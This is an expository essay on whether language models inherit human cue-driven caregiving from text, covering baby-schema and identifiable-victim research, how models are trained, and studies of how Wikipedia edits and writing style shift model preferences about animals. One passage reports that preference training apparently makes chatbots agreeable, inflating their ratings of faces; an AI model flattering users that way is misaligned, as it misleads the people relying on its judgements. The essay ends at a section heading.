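# Whether language models inherit human cue-driven caregiving from text

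## How cues trigger care in humans, and how language models are trained

Cue-driven caregiving is care set off by perceptible signs of youth, need or distress, whether or not the being in need is the carer's own child or can repay the help. For example, an adult on a train who hears a stranger's baby cry may find the sound unpleasant and hard to ignore, and may turn round, smile at the baby or offer the parent a hand without first weighing up reasons to do so. A language model, a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, might instead receive the sentence "The baby in the next seat would not stop crying." It processes the sentence as numbers standing for pieces of words and computes which piece is likely to come next. It has no ears or hormones, and no ancestors whose infants depended on care to survive. But the people who wrote its training text do react to crying babies,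 and they described much of what they felt and did. The model may therefore continue the sentence much as a caring person would, and may favour the baby when someone asks it what to do.

Whether language models have inherited anything from human caregiving depends on how cues trigger care in humans and what each stage of training does to a model.

### From cue to action

In humans, the caregiving response begins with a cue, something a person can see or hear, such as a round face or a cry. The cue can trigger a quick feeling such as tenderness or discomfort (the affective response), then a wish to approach and help (the motivation), and then the help itself (the action). Each step can occur without the next. Someone may find a baby sweet but have no wish to hold it, or may want to help but not act.

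Infant cries affect late stages of this sequence even in people with no children. *Regional Brain Responses in Nulliparous Women to Emotional Infant Stimuli* (Montoya, Landi and colleagues, 2012) reports brain scans of 17 childless women listening to the cries of unfamiliar babies. The cries activated areas that process sound and the strips of cortex that control movement and register touch. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (Vickers, Seidler and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people playing a version of the arcade game Whac-A-Mole did better and pressed harder after hearing infant cries than after hearing adult cries or birdsong. The players had no way to help an infant, so this result shows a readiness to move, not what they would have done for a real child.

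The affective step does not always come before helping. In Quanta Magazine's *How Did Altruism Evolve?* (2024), Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, explains that watching someone in distress can activate the observer's own brain areas for distress, and that the observer then acts to relieve the feeling. She adds that people often help without feeling empathy. Helping is therefore an imperfect sign of feeling even in humans, and inferring feeling from a machine's helpful sentences requires more caution still.

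### The baby schema

The best-studied cue is the look of a baby. In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a set of bodily features, the baby schema, makes adults find a creature sweet and want to look after it. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, translate his list: a relatively large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface, and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement. Most later authors also include a small nose and mouth, which appear in Lorenz's drawings but not on his list.

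Kawaguchi and Waller point out that researchers have used the term "baby schema" in two ways. Some mean any infant face as opposed to any adult face. Others mean a set of features that a face can have to a greater or lesser degree, so an adult or a dog can also score high. The second usage is closer to that of Lorenz, who held that young animals are cute only in proportion to the number and effectiveness of these features. It also allows cleaner experiments, because researchers can alter the features while keeping the baby the same.

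Glocker, Langleben and colleagues altered photographs of infants for *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009). They first measured face width, forehead height, eye size, nose length, nose width and mouth width in 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months. Then they used image software to make two new versions of 17 of these faces, one with a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and the other with the opposite changes. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so that the pictures still looked like real babies. On the combined measure, the altered faces were about one standard deviation above and below the mean.

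The researchers recruited 122 undergraduates and analysed 106 after exclusions. Of these, 62 rated how cute each infant was and 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it, both on a scale from 1 to 5, with four seconds for each face. On both questions, the more baby-like versions scored highest, followed by the unaltered faces and then the less baby-like versions, and all of these differences were statistically significant. Cuteness ratings did not differ between men and women. When rating how much they would like to take care of the infant, women scored the more baby-like faces above the unaltered ones and men did not, although both sexes rated the less baby-like faces lowest.

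The experiment compared versions of the same infant, so differences in hair, eye colour and expression cannot explain the result. This is an improvement over earlier work with line drawings. However, the students only reported a wish to care for the infants, and the experiment did not test whether they would act on it. They also knew that they would see each infant in several versions, which may have made their responses to the versions differ more.

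The same group then showed the 51 faces to 16 childless women aged 20 to 28 in a brain scanner (Glocker, Langleben and colleagues, 2009, *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*). Activity rose with the amount of baby schema in four regions, including the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in anticipating reward. In the accumbens, the enhanced faces produced a stronger signal than either of the other versions, while the unaltered and less baby-like faces did not differ reliably. Activity there also rose and fell with activity in the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise faces. The researchers suggest that the fusiform gyrus encodes the features and passes them to the accumbens, which assigns them a value, and this would link the cue to motivation.

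The link to reward circuits is plausible, but the support for it is thin. The sample was only sixteen women, and two later studies of mothers, by a different group, found no difference in neural response between more and less baby-like faces. Kawaguchi and Waller report a suggestion that parenting experience explains the conflict, but note that nobody has shown this yet. They also doubt whether the six measurements capture what people respond to. Eye size alone predicts cuteness poorly, and people seem to respond to the face as a whole. The ratings of cuteness and of the wish to give care are therefore firmer evidence than the account of reward circuits.

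Nearly all of this work used pictures, but a text-only model receives no pictures. Some authors now define the baby schema more broadly. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* includes linguistic features as well as visual ones, so even a name can carry infant-like associations.

### Why care reaches strangers' infants and pets

Evolutionary theory has a simple account of why animals care for their own young. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed it as an inequality in 1964. A gene that disposes its bearer to help can spread when r × b > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their degree of relatedness. For a parent and child, r is one half, so the gene can spread when the benefit is more than twice the cost. For first cousins, r is one eighth, so the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. For a stranger's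 baby, r is close to zero, and the baby cannot return a favour, so going by the inequality alone, the adult on the train should feel little.

Preston argues that natural selection built a response to certain situations, which can also arise between non-relatives. Her model starts from rodents. A mother rat or mouse that hears the high-pitched calls of a pup outside the nest will fetch it back, and will keep doing so for hours. The hormones of pregnancy and birth enable this behaviour, but researchers can also elicit it in males and in females that have never mated. According to *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, repeated exposure to pups is enough to shift these animals from avoidance to approach, and the circuits involved can also drive the protection of unrelated young. These circuits overlap with those for reward and motivation in mammals, including humans.

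Preston derives from this the conditions under which people help strangers: the victim is vulnerable and helpless, he needs help immediately, and the observer knows what to do and expects to succeed. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she applies them to Wesley Autrey, who was standing on a New York subway platform with his two young daughters when a man had a seizure and fell onto the tracks. Autrey jumped down, pressed the man flat between the rails and lay on top of him while a train passed over them. Kin selection cannot directly explain the act, since Autrey risked leaving his children without a father to save a stranger. But the man was visibly as helpless as an infant, and Autrey judged correctly that they would both fit under the train.

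Vickers and colleagues, including Preston, tested the theory using only verbal cues, which makes their study particularly relevant to language models. They wrote descriptions of 12 charitable causes, some serving babies and children and others serving adults. Each description had four versions, which varied whether the help was immediate or preparatory and whether it was heroic or nurturing. The participants, 29 in a scanner and 117 in a laboratory, read the descriptions, earned tokens worth real money and chose how many to give away. They gave 69.2% of their tokens when the cause helped babies or children and 56.4% when it helped adults. Immediacy also raised donations, though this effect was barely statistically significant. Among the people in the scanner, those who most favoured the young in immediate need of nurture showed more activity in brain areas that prepare movement while they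 were still reading the descriptions.

Part of that gap may reflect neoteny bias, which is greater concern for beings that look or are described as baby-like than for others in equal need. The experiment does not isolate this bias, because the researchers varied immediacy and the type of help within each cause, but the age of the victims differed between causes. A donor might have preferred a children's charity for some reason other than the children's age. Greater need is an unlikely reason, because participants gave less to adults who would die without a rescue than to children who needed long-term care.

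Preston's account also predicts a salience bias, in which people feel more concern for someone whose need is vivid or easy to notice, even when others need help just as much. She argues that the brain evolved to respond to a sufferer directly in front of the observer. She connects this with the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described individual than to a group known only by numbers.

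To explain care for strangers' infants, Glocker and colleagues draw on the hypothesis that human ancestors were cooperative breeders, meaning that group members other than the mother helped raise the young. In such a group, it would have been useful for any potential carer to respond to any infant, so caring for unrelated babies would be part of the mechanism's function. The simpler kin-selection explanation treats it as a side effect of caring for one's own. The two explanations are compatible and hard to tell apart in people. How much of the response is innate is still disputed.

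Pets are easier to classify. Theories of cooperative breeding don't include them, so the response to them does look like overflow. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, used the same kind of method to alter the faces of humans, dogs and cats, and showed them to children aged three to six. The children looked longer at the more baby-like version whatever the species. In another experiment, reviewed by Kawaguchi and Waller, looking at a series of cute puppies changed how cute people then found human babies, which suggests a single process for both. Shelter dogs that make the wide-eyed "puppy" expression also get adopted sooner.

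Human babies have larger eyes relative to their faces than adults do, but in the photographs that Borgi and colleagues measured, kittens had slightly smaller eyes relative to their faces than adult cats. Enlarging a kitten's eyes therefore makes it look more like a human baby but less like a kitten. People respond to a pet's resemblance to a human infant, which an animal can have without being young or needing anything.

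### Care that cues explain less well

Preston's conditions for a fast, unreflective response are mostly absent when a disabled adult needs care. An adult who needs help each day with washing or eating does not have an infant's proportions, and the need usually lasts for years without a crisis. A passer-by may not know what help would be useful or whether the person wants any, and many disabled people need no care at all. Repetition also weakens such a response. Preston cites research in which anaesthetists, who give painful injections as part of their job, reacted much less than other people to videos of needles, partly because they knew the injection had a good purpose.

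People do provide this care, often for decades, so something else must sustain it. Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* that sustained care in infancy, old age and ill health most often comes from parents, siblings, adult children and spouses. They describe an asymmetric relationship in which the carer uses greater abilities or resources for the other's good without demanding direct repayment. This fits both the father of a newborn and the husband of a woman with multiple sclerosis, but the husband's care rests on a shared history and a promise. In both cases, social norms and laws also assign duties to families and public services. Thomas and colleagues also note that caring for another adult may mean helping that person reach a goal the carer thinks mistaken. This takes restraint, which the reaction to a baby's face does not supply.

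*Social interdependencies*, a paper on the evolutionary roots of morality, distinguishes between reactive and proactive parental care. Parents have to respond to signs of need, but they also have to act without them, as when a parent out looking for food returns to young it can neither see nor hear. Cue-driven caregiving is the reactive kind. Much of human care for disabled adults, and for children too, is proactive or provided by institutions, so a model that had learned only to react to cues would have learned only part of how people care for one another.

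### How developers train a language model

Training starts with predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token a little more probable next time. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, writes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that even an impressive system like GPT-3, an early model, learned from the simple goal of predicting the next few words.

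The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose a story runs "The baby began to cry, so her father" and the next word is "lifted". A model that gave "lifted" a probability of 0.6 has an error of about 0.5. A model that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6, and its weights need to change more. Reducing this error over an enormous amount of text forces the model to learn spelling and grammar, and then regularities about the world, including what fathers in stories tend to do when babies cry. The model learns this regularity because it improves its predictions, without anyone telling it that comforting a baby is good.

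This stage produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may answer a question or add more questions, as if the page were an exam paper. It can continue a nurse's diary or a cruel stepfather's speech, because it has learned to predict both kinds of writing. The question of whether a base model "cares" about infants is therefore ambiguous unless we specify the text it is continuing.

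Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect examples of requests paired with good answers and continue training the model on them. Training still uses next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more selective body of text. Afterwards, the model tends to respond to a question by answering it. The people who write or select the examples also decide, deliberately or not, what a good answer about a frightened child or an injured dog sounds like.

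In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In RL from human preferences, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Some methods leave out the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and some use another language model in place of the human judges.

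RL on checkable tasks uses software, rather than human opinion, to judge the model's attempts. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that must pass a set of tests, and earns a reward if the software finds the attempt correct. The reward depends only on what the software measures. Because no person has to read the attempts, developers can run this training at great scale, and it has become a large part of how they train models to reason and to carry out long tasks.

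These stages produce the assistant character, the consistent persona that a trained model presents. The base model learned to predict many kinds of speaker, and the later training makes a helpful, fairly even-tempered speaker by far the most likely to appear. Developers shape this character deliberately, but they build on what the base model already learned. If helpful speakers in human writing also tend to be kind to children and animals, the character may acquire that kindness too, even if no one trained for it specifically.

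### Inherited concern

Inherited concern is a model's tendency, acquired from predicting human text, to favour the welfare of vulnerable beings. The definition has a behavioural part and a causal part. Researchers can measure the behavioural part by asking a model to divide money between charities, choose whom to rescue or advise someone who has found a stray kitten, while varying the cues and holding the need constant.

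It is harder to establish why an assistant shows concern for infants. It could have learned this from the text it was first trained on, from the tuning examples, or from human judges who preferred warmer answers because they themselves respond to babies. Only the first is inheritance in the strict sense, and testing a finished assistant cannot distinguish between the three. Comparing the assistant with the base model it was built from gets closer, but the comparison has to account for the base model writing in whatever voice the preceding text suggests.

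The term does not imply feeling. In humans, an affective response usually comes between the cue and the wish to help, and nobody has established what, if anything, comes between them in a model. Gopnik describes human carers as people who extend their own interests to include those of another, and it is an open question whether a language model has interests to extend. Even if a model favoured the crying baby in every choice researchers gave it, that would not show whether it has interests.

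## How concern could pass from people to a model through text

A text-only model encounters a baby's cry as the word "cry" and whatever else the writer chose to add, so any concern it inherits depends on what people wrote about the cue and their response to it.

### What survives in writing

Suppose a family finds an abandoned puppy. A model can learn something different from each text written about it. The father messages a neighbour that the puppy is small, wet and shivering, which gives the cue without a response. His daughter posts that she burst into tears and could not leave it there, which links the cue to a response. A shelter publishes an appeal for the cost of an operation, which links the cue to a request for action. Under the appeal, a stranger comments that people who dump dogs should go to prison, which states a norm that would apply equally to a dog without the cue.

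Text preserves some sensory information well. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compares model and human ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense. All the models except GPT-3.5 gave ratings close to the human ones, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. Even so, every model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

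But people leave much of what triggers their concern out of their writing. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) predicted people's beauty ratings of images from the internal states of several kinds of neural network. Networks trained on images alone accounted for the vast majority of the explainable variation in the ratings. Beauty is not cuteness, but if the same holds for a baby's face, much of what moves people lies in features that nobody puts into words. Parents write "look at that little face" and rarely mention the height of the forehead, so their writing records their reaction better than it records the baby schema that prompted it.

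### Concern as a mixture of authors

A base model has to predict writers who disagree. We can describe its prediction as an average over the kinds of author who might have written the text so far:

p(care | cue, context) = Σ p(author | context) × p(care | cue, author)

The left side is the probability that the next passage expresses care, given the cue and the surrounding text. On the right, p(author | context) is the probability of each kind of author given the context, and p(care | cue, author) is the probability that that kind of author would respond to the cue with care. The sum is over all kinds of author.

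Here is an invented example with three kinds of author and one young animal in distress.

| Kind of author | Chance of expressing care | Weight in a general context | Weight in a farming context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting forum | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| News report | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Livestock manual | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the general context, the probability of care is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.48. In the farming context, it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is more than four times as likely to express care in the general context, although the animal and each author's attitude are the same in both.

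The weights also change as the text continues. If the first sentence in the general context expresses care, the parenting forum becomes a more likely source, and its weight rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.48, or about 0.56. Assuming that each author's sentences are independent, the probability that the next sentence expresses care rises from 0.48 to about 0.67. A warm opening therefore makes a warm continuation more likely, even if nothing new has happened to the animal.

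Experiments are hard to interpret because a cue can change both which kind of author the model imitates and how much concern that author shows. Replacing "weaner pig", a farmer's term for a young pig that has left its mother, with "piglet" may make every author a little more tender, but it also makes the author less likely to be a farmer. A researcher who sees the model's concern rise after the swap cannot tell how much of the rise comes from each effect. Comparisons between a base model and an assistant have the same problem, because later training could make the model more likely to imitate kind authors or change how a given author responds.

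The formula describes a model's output, but the network need not work that way internally or contain a list of authors. Almost any set of predictions could be written as a mixture, given enough freedom to choose the authors. The formula therefore explains something only if the kinds of author can be identified independently, for example by giving the model the opening of a real livestock manual.

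### Three hypotheses about what the model learns

A model could reduce its prediction error on all this writing in several ways, and they lead to different behaviour.

The simplest possibility is that the model copies the link from cue to care, including its biases. Writers respond more warmly to a big-eyed puppy than to a scarred old dog, so the model would too. This copied-link hypothesis predicts neoteny bias and salience bias in models, including base models. It also predicts weak concern when the usual cues are missing, as when an adult calmly mentions that he cannot afford his medication.

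Alternatively, the model may learn a general concept of need. Hunger, pain and danger lead to help in stories about infants, adults and animals, and one concept covering all these cases may predict text more efficiently than many separate associations. A model that relies on this concept does not need the cue, so it would respond equally to equal need, whatever the sufferer looks like. Its concern should extend to animals that people seldom write about with affection, provided the text makes their need clear.

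Another possibility, the public-ideals hypothesis, is that the model learns the values people publicly endorse. Its answers should then follow approved opinion. It would favour children in a rescue, because many people say that children come first, but it would deny that a prettier child deserves more. The hypothesis also predicts a gap between the values the model professes when asked and the choices it makes when they are part of another task.

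Two adult dogs of the same age need the same operation and have the same chance of recovery. One has a round face and large eyes, and the other has a long muzzle and small eyes. A model that has copied the human link between babyish features and care gives more money to the round-faced dog. A model that responds to need splits the money evenly, and so does a model that follows the ideals people express publicly, since few people would defend choosing by face shape.

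Replacing the dogs with an adult dog and a piglet in equal pain could distinguish all three hypotheses. A model that responded to need would still split evenly between them, one with a bias towards baby-like features would favour the piglet, and one that followed public opinion in many countries would favour the dog. But writers are probably warmer about dogs too, so a model that copied their reactions might also choose the dog. The hypotheses could also all be true, each to a different degree for different beings.

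Evidence for the public-ideals hypothesis is suggestive but cannot establish where a model's answers come from. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave seven questions about ethics and five classic dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The models broadly agreed with one another and commonly stressed fairness, human welfare and preventing harm. The researchers warn that models, like people, may describe themselves in socially desirable terms. They also note that a model may rank care and fairness first because of the arguments common in public text, the priorities of later safety training, or both.

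Specific judgements can reveal more than general principles. The models in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) judged the use of animals for fur wrong 49% of the time, but their use for meat only 28% of the time. That gap seems to reflect common opinion more than any difference in what the animals need.

### The skew of the written record

Public writing is a poor sample of how people treat the vulnerable. A charity appeal exists to raise money, so its author chooses the child or dog, and the details, most likely to move readers. People also post more readily about strays they rescued than about strays they passed by. When they discuss morality in public, they tend to say what they think they should do rather than what they do. A model that learned from such writing would probably overestimate how often a cue leads people to help.

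The skew differs from one kind of being to another. Writing about human infants is mostly affectionate or at least protective, while much of the technical writing about pigs treats distress as a yield problem. Writing about disabled adults includes both appeals that present them as helpless and first-person accounts that object to this portrayal. The overall tone of a model's training text is therefore a poor guide to the model's likely attitude to any one group.

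Models have learned to write appeals. In the experiment reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants read appeals by people and by language models, and could then donate from a bonus. The models' appeals received 52.7% of the average participant's donations, a small but statistically significant advantage. This skill does not show a preference, because a model can write a good appeal for a child without favouring the child when it has to choose.

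Developers also introduce a skew by choosing how often each source appears in training. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) reports that The Pile, a public training collection, gives Wikipedia about three times its natural weight, and that two others, RedPajama and Dolma, give it two to five times. An editor who adds a paragraph about battery cages to Wikipedia therefore has more influence than someone who posts the same paragraph on a blog.

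### What Wikipedia edits change

Brazilek and her co-authors tried to measure that influence. A loose group of volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 articles, mostly adding sourced material on animal welfare to pages about restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules. They were written for human readers, whereas some researchers have since written documents about compassion to train models.

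To trace the effect, Brazilek and colleagues paired 36 of the volunteers' animal-welfare sections with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. They computed how training on each section would change the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They then compared these changes with the change that would help the model predict each of a set of queries. For queries about animal welfare, the animal-welfare sections made up 68% of the five closest matches, against 50% by chance. For other queries about the same companies, such as how many stores they had, they made up 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

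They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and estimated how much worse its predictions would become without each one. They repeated this with five different training orders, and each time the ten passages that mattered most for animal-welfare queries all came from the volunteers.

Finally, they trained one copy of the small model on only the edited sections and another on only the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means better prediction. On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the edited sections scored 8.4, 32% lower than the other copy's 12.4. The original model scored 11.9.

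These results show, unsurprisingly, that a model learns about animal welfare from text on the subject, but not that it becomes more concerned about animals. A model trained on text about a supermarket's broken promise on cage-free eggs will predict the words "cage-free" better whether or not it has become more concerned about hens. The researchers acknowledge that they measured prediction and not what a chatbot tells its users. They still conclude, from a rough calculation of how little the edits are diluted in a larger training set, that the edits have already shaped how the largest commercial models handle the subject. They did not test any of those models. They also work with animal-welfare organisations, and the result helps the case for more such editing.

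### Which features of writing move a model

In *Assert, don't describe*, a second study from the same organisation, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried to separate concern from vocabulary. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals on farms, in laboratories, in homes and in the wild. The passages in each pair covered the same topic but differed in one of ten features of style, with 100 pairs for each feature. In a moral vocabulary pair about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, one passage refers to cruelty and a moral duty to free the animal, while the other refers to a protocol and a risk of contamination. In a concrete detail pair, a crew member feels cold steel and hears claws scraping in one passage, while in the other he notices movement in the duct.

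For each feature, they trained one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They did this with Llama 3.2 1B and with Mistral 7B v0.3, which is about seven times larger. They ran each condition five times, producing 200 trained copies in total.

They tested every copy on 50 questions about animals. Each question had two prepared answers, one that took the pro-animal side and one that acknowledged the animals' interests but reached a different conclusion, for instance by accepting a trade-off. The two answers shared nearly all of their animal-welfare vocabulary, so familiarity with those words alone could not explain a preference for one answer. The preference score was the pro-animal answer's average log-probability per token minus the other answer's.

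Before any of this training, both base models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. The average score was +0.774 for Llama and +0.594 for Mistral, so each token of the pro-animal answer was typically about 2.2 times as probable as a token of the alternative for Llama, and 1.8 times for Mistral. This is the study's most important result on inheritance, because neither model had been trained as an assistant, so the preference must come from the text they learned to predict. But the questions concern animal welfare, and people who write about that subject tend to care about it, so the questions may have given those authors most of the weight in the mixture. The same models might prefer different answers if the questions followed the opening of a livestock manual.

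The table gives each feature's effect, which is the score after training on passages with the feature minus the score after training on passages without it.

| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
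| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediate time frame | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First-person perspective | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedged language | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model picks up a position from text that asserts one, but only the scene from text that describes a scene. A feature can have a positive effect in the table even when training on passages that contain it made the model less pro-animal. On Llama, passages with emotion words lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.656, while passages without them lowered it further, to 0.485. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative claims and severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point.

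The effect of moral vocabulary fits the public-ideals hypothesis, since people use words like "cruelty" to express what one should think. The negative effect of sensory detail counts against a simple version of the copied-link hypothesis, in which vivid description alone passes on concern. But sensory details such as cold steel and scraping claws are not the cues that prompt care in people. Passages about trembling, fright and bleeding come closer, and copies trained on them scored higher than copies trained on matching passages without emotion words or severe harm, although the difference for emotion words was not significant on Mistral. Severe harm had a similar effect on both models, but this fits either of two hypotheses, because an animal with deep wounds shows stronger signs of distress and also needs more help. None of the ten features was youth or a baby-like appearance, so the study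 does not directly test neoteny bias.

The researchers point out that the pro-animal answers tended to be plain statements, while the alternatives tended to contain concessions. Training on confident sentences could make a model prefer plain statements on any subject, which may explain part of the effects of certainty and hedging. The five repetitions used the same passages and the same 50 questions, so the significance tests show that the results hold when the models are retrained, but not that other passages would produce them. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026.

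The study does improve on the Wikipedia work by controlling for vocabulary. Brazilek and Dunn first measured perplexity and found apparent effects for moral vocabulary and hedging. When they rewrote the passages so that both versions used nearly the same animal-welfare words, the effects almost vanished. The model had been learning vocabulary, which may also explain the 32% difference in the Wikipedia study.

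### What images add

Many current models also learn from pictures, which might restore the part of the cue that writing leaves out. But they still learn about pictures partly through language. CLIP, an influential method that OpenAI published in 2021, trains two networks together on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a caption, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. If people often caption photographs of round-faced babies with "so cute", the lists for those photographs end up close to the list for "cute".

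Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested how 43 CLIP models associate the word "cute" with faces. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces that people had already rated on 34 attributes, including cuteness. For each face, they measured how much more closely a model matched it to a caption describing someone cute than to one describing the opposite. They correlated this score with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ranking of faces and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.41 for models trained on 80 million images, 0.67 for 400 million and 0.65 for 2.3 billion. Across all the attributes, the models' scores matched human ratings best where people agreed most with one another.

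Earlier work, such as *Sense Beyond Expressions* (2015), obtained human-like cuteness scores by training a model directly on people's scores. The CLIP models learned theirs from ordinary captions, so a human response to faces can pass into a model without anyone intending it. But the models acquired only an association with a word. People also tend to rate younger faces as cuter, so part of the correlation could come from the models recognising age. Testing the models on altered photographs of the same infant, like those Glocker and colleagues used, would rule this out.

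Research on attractiveness, a different judgement from cuteness, suggests that chatbots may also inflate their ratings out of learned politeness. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 102 faces by Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok with those of 2,513 people. The models ranked the faces much as people did, but gave higher scores and used a narrower range. The researchers, who work for a company that sells beauty advice, cite evidence that training on human preferences makes models agreeable. If that explains the higher scores, they come from later training, while the ranking comes from captions, and a study of cuteness would have to separate these two effects.

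*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that seeing a victim can make a model's concern less like a human's. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.2 90B, the same moral dilemmas as text, as captions the model had written itself, and as images in the style of a sandbox video game. In text, LLaMA's probability of sacrificing some people to save others rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the trade became more favourable. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. The researchers also varied the characters' age, species and profession. The models' preferences between these groups were clear in text but collapsed with images.

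Yang and colleagues compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people. The comparison is doubtful because people usually favour the young intuitively, whereas the models' preferences between groups faded here. A simpler reading is that these models learned whom to favour mainly from language and apply what they learned less reliably to pictures. Game characters also probably have less of the baby schema than photographs do, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a real infant's face.

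No published study appears to have tested whether baby schema makes an image-trained model more willing to give care. *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species* describes a suitable method, used with people, that involves hypothetical adoptions and donations for more and less cute infants and puppies. Researchers could give a model the same choices and state in writing that every infant or puppy needs the same help.

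## Whether models favour a single vivid victim

Psychologists have long studied the identifiable victim effect using charity appeals that describe one particular victim. Unlike a baby's face, which is hard to put into words, these appeals are already mostly text, so researchers can give the experiments to a text-only model almost unchanged.

### The effect in people

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey, then gave them a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that any donation would go to her. The other gave figures, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Participants put real money into sealed envelopes. Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on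 average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only by reducing donations to Rokia. In a later experiment, adding the famine figures to Rokia's story cut donations to her from $2.38 to $1.43. In another, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave her less than people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby".

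Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims increases giving only when there is one victim. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, and said that treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels in either case. Adding an age, a name and a photograph raised the average offer for a single child from 47 to 84 shekels, but adding only the age did not raise it. The average offer for the group stayed at about 44 shekels even with all three details. When 78 other students could give real money, they gave an average of 6.4 shekels to a single identified child and 3.2 to an identified group of eight.

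Kogut and Ritov caution that their victims were "attractive young children" and that other victims might not produce the effect. The children were all two years old, so a photograph both made the victim more vivid and showed the baby schema.

Researchers compare such results using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers:

d = (M_identified − M_statistical) / s

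The two Ms are the average donations, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how far individual donations typically lie from their average. In the first Rokia experiment, s was roughly $1.90, so the gap of $1.66 gives a d of about 0.9. If donations followed a bell curve, a random donor to Rokia would give more than a random donor to the statistical victims about 74% of the time, compared with 53% if d were 0.1.

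Later research points to a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments, cited in *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), put the average at d = 0.10 for a single identified victim and near zero for identified groups. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, then ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. The type of victim explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, but an estimated 0% in the replication, with an upper limit of 0.3% (d of about 0.11). The replication therefore rules out an effect as large as the original but not one as small as the meta-analytic average. Its donations were hypothetical, which may account for part of the difference.

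This uncertainty makes a similar result in a model harder to interpret. Charity appeals and psychology textbooks say that one child moves people more than a million do, so a model could learn to favour a single victim from them even if real donors hardly do.

### Sixteen models with five dollars

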